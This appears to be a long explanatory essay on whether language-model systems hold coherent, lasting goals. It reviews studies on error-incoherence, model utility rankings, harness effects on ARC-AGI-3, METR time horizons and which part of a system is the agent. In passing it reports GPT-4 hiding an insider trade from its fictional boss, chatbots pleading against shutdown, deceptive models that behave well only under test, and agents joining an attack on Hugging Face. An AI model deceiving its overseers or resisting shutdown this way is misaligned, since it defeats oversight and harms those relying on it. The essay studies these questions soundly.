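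The reply makes a good case for orchestration but doesn't establish more. A single run could keep to one project from beginning to end, and the next run of the same weights could do the same for another user's project. Completing long tasks doesn't require the weights to contain one lasting goal, or the system to behave consistently under every kind of questioning. If the main worry about AI is a goal that persists across all its runs, this argument gives little support to that worry.

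Defenders of the reply sometimes also suggest that the parts of a mind that plan ahead will gradually take control, because parts without long-term aims do nothing to shape its future. But a part of a network can't take control just by planning. The training data and the scoring rule largely determine how the weights change, and they may reward short-term impulses, or reward only those long-term plans that follow fixed rules of conduct.

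Conflict between two impulses might also lead to a compromise, because it frustrates both. Someone who wants to sleep but can't resist reading online arguments in bed may decide to leave the phone in another room. Such a compromise makes the person's trade-offs more consistent without reducing their aims to one. It requires something that can foresee the conflict and act to prevent it. The arithmetic units that Nikankin and colleagues found can't work out such a compromise, though a language model that writes out its reasoning might notice a conflict and plan around it.

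### One fixed goal

The strongest version of the claim is that capable systems will have strong coherence, meaning that they always act to maximise a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Sceptics point out that evolution selected animals for leaving offspring but produced animals that value play, friendship and safety for their own sake, and value them more in some situations than in others. The sceptics infer that evolution and gradient descent both produce systems that repeat the kinds of thinking that worked in the past, which is close to what shard theory holds.

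A system with varied and changeable values might rebuild itself as a maximiser once it became clever enough. Sceptics think it would have little reason to, because it would judge the change by the values it already has. Most people, for example, would probably refuse a pill that gave them one simple goal forever.

The comparison with animals has a weakness, because an advanced AI might be able to rewrite its own code or weights, and no animal can do the equivalent to its brain. A system with changeable values could also build a separate maximiser without becoming one. A strongly coherent system might come into existence in either way, but this isn't evidence that ordinary training tends to produce one. The evolutionary evidence is also indirect, and measurements of how consistently language models behave are a better guide to what training does.

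### A planner that is coherent by construction

A programmer can get coherence without selection. Wentworth's number game allows $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves. Instead of checking them all, a hand-written program can fill in a table backwards from the last turn, which takes only 1,000 values, each calculated from four options. Every value satisfies the Bellman equation because the program computed it with that equation. The player then has the best move for every number on every turn, including in situations nobody has tested.

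Courier A's numbered map works in much the same way, since the number on every open square except the parcel's must be one more than the lowest number next to it. If a fault changes a 5 to a 1, the courier will stop when it reaches that square, because no neighbouring square has a lower number. Comparing the square with its neighbours would reveal the fault. Courier B has no rule that makes its moves on neighbouring squares fit together. Training can make them fit, but mostly in the kinds of layout the courier trains on.

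A coherent courier can still have the wrong numbers, since courier A may be using an old map. Coherence about one goal also doesn't extend to a second. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that sends courier A back to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20%, and lets it leave again once it reaches 20%. If the parcel is far away, the courier will keep setting out and turning back. The route-finding and the battery check both work as intended, but together they prevent any delivery. The programmer can fix this by making the courier charge fully before it leaves. If a full charge still isn't enough for every delivery, she has to decide how much a parcel is worth compared with a stranded courier, because the planning method doesn't determine that number.

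## How consistent the errors and choices of language models are

If a language model gets a question wrong and is asked again, it may give the same wrong answer, a different wrong answer, or the right one. A model pursuing an unwanted goal would tend to fail the same way each time, while one that merely lost track of the task would fail differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is consistent and how much varies, and how these proportions change with longer tasks and bigger models.

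### Splitting the error

They borrowed a formula from statistics that divides a system's average error over many attempts into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely single answers scatter around the average. Statisticians usually get their different answers by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept one trained model and ran it repeatedly on the same question. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all questions $q$:

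$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{Variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{Error}(q)}$$

Suppose a model has to write code that passes one test, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The target is 1. If the model passes with probability $p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and its total squared error is $1-p$.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
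|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a more accurate model scores as less coherent. The measure adds information beyond accuracy only when there are several tests. For example, two models might each pass half of ten tests on average. One has definite gaps in its ability, always passing the same five tests and failing the others, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other is unreliable on every test, passing each half the time, and scores 0.5.

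Courier A, the hand-written program, repeats every mistake exactly when it gets the same map and parcel position, so its error-incoherence is 0 however bad the map is. Courier B's error-incoherence depends partly on its harness. If the harness always picks the most probable move, courier B also repeats its mistakes, but if the harness picks moves at random according to the four probabilities, the mistakes vary. Consistent faults are easier to find because a single run exposes them, while a fault that occurs a tenth of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs.

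### Models, tasks and samples

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. All write out reasoning before they answer. The research was done in the summer of 2025, and the models' developers have since released more capable ones.

Two of the task sets, GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. The researchers also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests for each, and scored it with the squared error in the table above. In another set, models answered questions about themselves, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

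Every model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, each model made three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions placed before the real one, so the variance comes from both the change of examples and chance in the model's output. In a check with 100 attempts per question, the overall figures settled at about 30 attempts, though figures for single questions may need more.

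For the multiple-choice questions, the main results use a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities. A version based on squared errors showed the same pattern. In the main results for Claude and the OpenAI models, the model had to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so its answer could reflect uncertainty instead of being a guess.

On a question with four options, the squared-error version of this measure gives 0 to a model that always picks the same wrong option and 0.5 to one that picks at random. A model that switches from a consistent wrong answer to random guessing therefore becomes more accurate but less coherent by this measure.

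### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that error-incoherence rose with length across models and tasks. On SWE-bench, where they measured length by the number of actions the model took, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence but had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at any given length, although the larger models answered more questions correctly.

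Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared attempts at the same question and split them at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that the provider offers, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause inconsistency by itself. A model that reasons for longer than it usually does on a question may instead have run into difficulty, which would explain both the length and the inconsistency.

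Averaging several answers also reduces error-incoherence. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, and the bias stayed the same. For the model that passes nine times in ten, averaging nine attempts would reduce the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and leave the squared bias at 0.01. The error would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging isn't possible for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

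### Bigger models

The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, bigger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call that rise noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly for hard ones. Error-incoherence also rose on the hardest MMLU questions in the Gemma3 family, but not in the Llama3 family.

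In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a hand-written optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a bowl in four dimensions, curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. At each step, the program moved a short, fixed distance in the steepest downhill direction. Each transformer read its position as a string of digits and wrote its next step the same way. The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million weights. Each one took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own output to update its position.

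Bigger transformers finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence went up. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That conclusion depends on what counts as variance here. The transformers always wrote their most probable digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variation came from the different starting points. If a transformer always stopped one unit short of the lowest point, and its starting points lay evenly on all sides, its average final position would be exactly right. Its entire error would then count as variance under the formula, even though it made the same mistake every time.

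The third piece of evidence is a survey published in 2023 by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher in intelligence generally ranked lower in coherence. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

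The survey recorded the opinions of eleven people. Its question about coherence combined three criteria: whether a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, whether the entity's goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A large company pursues far more aims than a worm, so it will do worse on the first criterion even if it coordinates those aims well.

### What the critics dispute

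Many readers objected to calling this measure "incoherence". A model that completes a long project in 999 of 1,000 attempts has organised its work very well, but if the project counts as one pass-or-fail test, its incoherence score is 0.999. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. The researchers accepted part of this criticism, adopting the narrower name "error-incoherence" and revising their blog post to clarify that the measure describes what errors consist of, not how often they happen.

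Sohl-Dickstein still defends the measure. He argues that developers already work hard to reduce the total error, and that people also need to know what the remaining failures will look like. In his view, a model that pursues a different unwanted aim in each run is less dangerous than one that pursues the same unwanted aim every time. This is reasonable for harms that take sustained effort across many runs, though one bad run can do plenty of damage.

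A more serious objection is that bias need not come from a goal. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong 30 times out of 30 probably has a misconception about chemistry. Similarly, small transformers that miss the lowest point of the bowl are unable to find it, and no one thinks they are aiming for another point. Everitt and colleagues separated lack of ability from lack of a goal by estimating what a model could have achieved. Dividing error into bias and variance doesn't include such an estimate, so it can't show how much of the consistent error comes from pursuing the wrong goal.

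Trained networks can also fail competently and consistently in conditions that these tasks don't cover, as the CoinRun network did when researchers moved the coin. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a deceptive model would show up as high bias in his framework, since it would repeatedly bring about the same unwanted outcome. But researchers would not detect this bias if the model behaved well whenever they tested it.

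The questions about the models themselves are closer to the subject of goals, but they only show what models write about their own behaviour. In one example, a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set.

Critics also doubt that comparing long and short attempts removes the effect of difficulty. On some questions, a short argument can make only one answer look plausible, while a long argument could lead to any of several. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering, and the comparison can't rule this out.

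As for size, critics complained that the paper emphasised rises in error-incoherence when most of its comparisons between language models showed no change or a fall. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings, the survey and the imitated optimiser, showed a clear rise, and the third was mixed. But only the mixed setting measures full-sized language models. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better.

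The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model producing text is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and very few possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. Critics answer that very few write grammatical English either, yet training easily produces ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that every useful property takes work to produce, and says this is his point. Neither argument settles whether training will make models optimise reliably before or after it gives them the right objective.

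Within this framework, a model can still consistently pursue the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Better training shrinks only the first gap. If developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect that mistake to make up most of a very capable model's error, so they want more research on badly chosen rewards.

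The correlation between long attempts and scattered errors holds despite the criticism, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. It is also useful in practice, because a second attempt is more likely to correct a scattered error than a consistent one. The experiments give very little evidence about whether a much more capable system would have a lasting goal of its own.

### Choices between outcomes

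When a model chooses between a kayak and a horse, there is no right answer against which to measure error, but we can still check whether its choices are consistent with each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model was shown two outcomes at a time and had to choose the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B".

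The researchers generally asked each question ten times and presented the two outcomes in both orders. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs whose order was still unclear. They then fitted a model in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, as if its value to the language model fluctuated from one moment to the next. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their averages by the typical size of the fluctuations:

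$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then converts $z$ into the probability of choosing $x$. A $z$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a $z$ of 1 gives 0.84.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, including choices left out of the fitting. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

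Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were also more consistent in other ways. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In 20 small scenarios, their utilities for early states better reflected where those states were likely to lead. This effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, for instance by making hard work lower the chance of promotion. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

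These results show consistent choices, but a simple program can also choose consistently. A few lines of code that always chose the outcome with the longer description, breaking ties alphabetically, would never choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and a utility function would fit those choices perfectly. The results for gambles and for paths to promotion are more interesting because they depend on what the descriptions mean.

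Size may have this effect because larger models understand the descriptions better and have learned from text what people usually prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. A ranking learned this way might affect what a model does, but nearly all of the evidence consists of stated preferences. Retraining can also change the ranking. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 comparisons decided by simulated American citizens, its agreement with such citizens on other comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

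### What happens with a neutral option

The most widely noticed result concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They got such figures by asking about different numbers of lives and fitting a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

A small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate on such a curve. Suppose two countries both have $a = 0.2$ and their values of $b$ differ by 0.46. Dividing 0.46 by 0.2 gives 2.3, which is about the natural logarithm of 10, so the exchange rate is about ten to one. But if the two variances sum to 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

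Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o on two response scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in 100% of the comparisons.

This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a firm ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't prove that the model is neutral. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked directly. Its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal while leaving a slight leaning that appears in forced choices. Adding lives to one side would help to test whether it is neutral. A model that really valued all lives equally should choose eleven lives over ten, whichever countries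 they were in. If it still answered "No preference", that would be either a sign of a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes or a stock reply.

The test also covered one model and one sensitive topic. Khan and colleagues didn't vary model size or repeat the comparison of 500 outcomes, so they didn't test the finding that utilities fit larger models better.

Their other experiments also show how much the format can matter. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an option, often moved the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of average answers across countries. In a simulated hiring task, models compared job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such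 as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasons before rating the letters significantly changed the ratings for three of the six pairs of values.

Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long extracts of software work. But the outcomes ranged from global devastation to a free apartment, so almost any reader would put many of the pairs in the same order. Such pairs keep the correlation between two rankings high even if the order of closely matched outcomes changes. The result with software extracts also fits poorly with the 2026 experiments by Ding and colleagues, in which long coding sessions changed the tastes some models reported, though those models were newer and the sessions were records of real work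 with an AI system.

Some of the instability may express indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted many models' choices much better after this averaging, and they infer that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. The better fit supports treating these answers as ties, but a bias towards one letter would produce the same pattern, because it matters most when two outcomes are close.

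### Orderly preferences from varying answers

A model can have orderly preferences overall even if its single answers vary a lot. Suppose three outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 0.84 for choosing A over B, the same for B over C, and 0.98 for A over C. A model asked twice whether it prefers A or B will give two different answers 27% of the time. If it is asked about each of the three pairs once, its answers will form a cycle only about 4% of the time. If it is asked about A and B twenty times, the majority of its answers will favor A more than 99% of the time.

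The same answers can look inconsistent when one examines only the errors. If A is the right answer to the first question, the model is right with probability 0.84, so its error-incoherence is also 0.84. Mazeika and colleagues would report a clear preference for A, and Hägele and colleagues would report that most of the error comes from variance. Both would be correct, because the fitted utilities describe what the model tends to choose, while error-incoherence describes how it departs from the right answer.

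The tasks in the two studies also differed. A model that must reply with a single letter has few chances to go wrong, whereas one that reasons at length or takes dozens of actions can make an error at any step, and each step starts from the result of the last. Consistent answers to short questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will keep the same priorities throughout a long task.

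## What the surrounding software adds, and which part is the agent

A model that answers with a single letter needs almost no software around it, but a task with hundreds of steps needs a harness, an ordinary program that calls the network again and again. Some of the system's apparent determination comes from this program.

### One cycle of a tool-using system

Suppose a third courier, version C, has a language model in place of version B's small network. At the start of each cycle, its harness puts together a text. The text contains standing instructions ("fetch the parcel, but come back if it isn't worth the trip"), a list of the tools the model may use, notes from earlier deliveries, and the history of the run so far. The network continues this text, usually with some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, such as "step: right". The harness recognises the request, checks that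 it is allowed, and runs the motor. It adds the result, perhaps "blocked by a wall", to the history and begins the next cycle. In outline:

```
history = instructions + tools + saved notes
repeat up to 200 times:
    reply = network(history)
    if reply contains no request: stop
    result = carry out the request
    history = history + reply + result
```

The surrounding code moves the courier and calls the network, which can't call itself. Without the line that begins "repeat", version C would take one step and stop. The code also stores the goal as a sentence, which it includes in every call, and handles retries, such as calling again when a server doesn't respond.

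The network interprets the situation and chooses what to do. Nobody wrote a rule that connects "blocked by a wall" with a detour, or a rule for deciding when a parcel isn't worth the trip. Some of the persistence also comes from the network, because the loop ends when the network stops making requests. In the same harness, one model might try five routes while another reports failure after the first.

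Earlier experiments tested which part holds a goal by changing the text while keeping the weights, or the reverse. Chen's models broke a rule after a summary omitted it from the history. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal. Some continued with the wrong goal, while others returned to the assigned one. So a goal can pass from one network to another through the history, but whether it survives depends partly on the new network's weights.

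### The same weights in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player needed with the number people needed.

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol played these games so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to replace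 old history with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The gap was wider for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarising. It scored 99.9% on that harness at a lower reasoning setting.

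The reasoning setting greatly affected scores in the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly affected them in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2% in the Standard one. Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the Provider Adapter harness's advantage presumably came from how it handled the rest of the history.

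Similar software around weaker weights makes a much weaker player, so the harness alone doesn't explain the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with both settings turned on, and that was on the public games, which were easier for it than the semi-private ones used for Astra. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness therefore mixes the effect of the harness with that of the weights. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison.

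Which harness is fairer depends on the question being asked. OpenAI's models keep their reasoning during training, so a harness that discards it runs the network under conditions it wasn't trained for. ARC Prize wants one plain interface for every company's models, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it.

In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the trained network built something like courier A: one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it observed.

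### How long a task current systems can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a network and harness can complete together. Length here means the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve that relates this time to the chance of success, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. With a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative $\beta$ of 1, the chance is 80% for a ten-hour task and 20% for a 160-hour one.

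METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person, so the horizon isn't the time it can work alone. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems whose results a program can check, and AI systems do worse on messier work. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

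A time horizon also measures the weights and the surrounding software together. METR tries a new model on a small set of tasks, picks a harness that suits it, and fixes spurious failures before the full test.

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR then labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles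 roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

The update also added tasks that need judgement, and the models did poorly on them. The models designed new AI tests for METR's staff to use, but the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside a company are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. But part of the gap may come from how METR measures task length. METR times skilled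 people who are new to a project, and they take longer than someone who already knows it, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could count as much longer on METR's scale.

Even a week-long task shows only that the system can coordinate its steps while the harness keeps the task in the model's context, not that the model's weights encode a lasting goal.

### Weights and runs

All of a model's runs share only its weights, so a disposition that appears in every setting belongs to the weights. But the weights do nothing until a program calls them, and two runs can work against each other. One might haggle for a buyer while the other haggles for the seller. If the weights were a single agent, that agent would be undoing its own work and would fail Shea's requirement of some unity of purpose. It is more natural to say that the weights supply dispositions to many separate agents.

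A run has a better claim to being the agent, because it has a task, a history and the means to act. Chalmers takes a similar view, that what we talk to is the thread of memory that holds a conversation together. He says this thread has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning only that we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with beliefs and desires. The thread can continue when the provider switches models, so on his view each of the drifted runs that newer models took over would count as one subject, even where the new model abandoned the old goal.

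A run can contain less than its output suggests. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a user who asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "done". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers "7". Suppose that someone repeats the game many times, and that the harness always picks the most probable token until the user asks for the number, then picks at random according to the probabilities. Every game is in the same state up to the question, so if the answers differ, no run can have chosen its own number beforehand.

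Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds had made the same point in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. When a model plays the person who has thought of an object, the user may get a different object each time they regenerate the final answer, and each one will fit the earlier answers.

The argument doesn't rule out hidden intentions. If nearly every repeat of the game produced a 7, the weights would have a bias toward 7 that all the runs shared. The chess network Leela also stores information about its second move before it plays the first, though researchers had to experiment on its activations to show this. And if the model writes "7" in its private reasoning and the harness keeps that reasoning, the run does hold a number. So the software partly determines whether a run can keep an intention. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3,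 if the model leaves a plan out of its notes, the plan is gone by the next move unless the model works it out again.

Runs can also share a purpose. According to Levine, hundreds of agents took up the same goal in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Characters

Shanahan and his co-authors argue that a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is playing a character who fears being switched off, like the characters in many stories about AI. In their view, the network that produces the character has no goals of its own, not even pretended ones. They add that a role-played wish to survive could do as much harm as a real one if the chatbot had tools to act on it.

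That account suited the chatbots of 2023, which switched easily between characters. In Anthropic's persona selection model, Marks and colleagues keep the idea of characters and explain why one is now so steady. Pre-training teaches a network to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, we can ask what the Assistant would do. The broad effects of training a model on insecure code fit this account.

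Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network only runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has its own aims, which the Assistant character hides. Researchers could look for evidence by giving the same weights several very different characters and checking which dispositions appear in all of them. If a model picked up useless keys both as a pirate and as an accountant, the tendency would belong to the weights rather than to either character.

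Shkolnikov warns against treating a character's objective as the model's own. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It traded on an insider tip and hid this from its fictional boss. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied both the role and the objective, so the experiment doesn't show that a wish to deceive arose in the model.

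He is right about where the objective came from. But he counts a deceptive strategy as the model's own only if it arose independently of both the prompt and the training, and it is hard to see what in a trained network could meet that standard. Human goals might not meet it either, since people get theirs from evolution and upbringing. The source of a goal matters for prediction mainly because it indicates when the goal will be present. While a goal from the prompt lasts, a harness with access to a brokerage account would make the character's trades real.

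### The whole system

In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) attribute little agency to the whole system. They describe "agentic AI" as a way of delivering software to businesses, and compare splitting a job among several calls to a language model with splitting a program into subroutines. They think such a split adds no motivation or goal-orientation. They also expect that once a company has specified its goals well, it can often replace the language model with something smaller and simpler.

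Version C pursues the parcel for up to 200 steps with its loop but for only one step without it. A behavioural measure of goal-directedness would detect this difference, even though the loop itself has no desires. The case for treating the network alone as the agent is also weaker if the harness stores the goal and the memory, and an engineer can replace the network without interrupting the work.

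Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also denies that combining a model, memory and tools is enough to make an agent, but he thinks the right organisation of such parts is. The system must perceive its situation, hold commitments, weigh what matters now, respect limits on what it may do, and revise all of this in light of the results. If any of these is entirely missing, he doesn't count the system as an agent. A fuller agent also decides whether to act at all, which Version C can't do because it waits for an order. Version C would come closer if a timer woke the harness every minute and the network compared new messages with its standing duties, usually deciding to do nothing. Ferreira's paper presents a theory without experiments, and its five requirements are a proposal about what to count as an agent.

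On a stricter view, an agent needs a lasting internal state of its own that changes with experience and shapes later choices, as hunger and memory do in an animal. The network alone doesn't meet this requirement, because its weights are frozen and whatever changes during a run is lost when the run ends. The whole system can meet it by saving notes and using them in later runs, though a defender of the view may object that a file anyone can edit isn't the system's own.

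That objection proves little, because people rely on diaries, and drugs can alter a brain. A better objection is that notes work only if the harness supplies them and the network uses them. Lasting state also doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Courier A has it in its map, while a person who can no longer form new memories can still make tea on purpose. Lasting state lets a system pursue a goal for longer, but it seems wrong to require it for having a goal.

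The table compares the four candidates on the main tests. The verdicts are judgements about typical systems with frozen weights, and a particular product could differ.

| Candidate | Senses and acts | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Unity of purpose | Changing state that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only when a program calls them | No | Not across runs with different tasks | No |
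| Run | Yes, through the harness | Often, once the news is in its history | Usually, while the task stays in view | Until the run ends |
| Character | Only through a run | As far as the run does | Steady traits, but goals that vary with the prompt | None apart from the run's |
| Whole system | Yes | Yes, and in later runs too if it saves what it learned | Depends on the stored goals and on how its runs fit together | Yes, if saved notes guide later choices |

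For a single task, the best candidate for the agent is the run in its harness, because it combines a goal with the means to pursue it. Over a period of weeks, the best candidate is the whole system. The character is a useful guide to manner and values, and the weights explain what many runs have in common.

### Whether hand-written code makes it less of an agent

Räz would say that it does, but courier A is hand-written throughout and still passes the behavioural tests. What matters is how much the code fixes in advance. Suppose a programmer makes version C look once, plan, take eight steps and report. It will take all eight even if somebody removes the parcel after the second step. The loop described earlier is also hand-written, but it returns the result of each step to the network, which can then turn back.

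A harness can also make the whole system more flexible than its weights. If one run saves a note that the east door is now locked, the next run can take another route even though the weights haven't changed. The system has then adapted its rule for choosing routes to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues require this kind of adaptation of an agent, and the frozen weights could not have adapted this way on their own.
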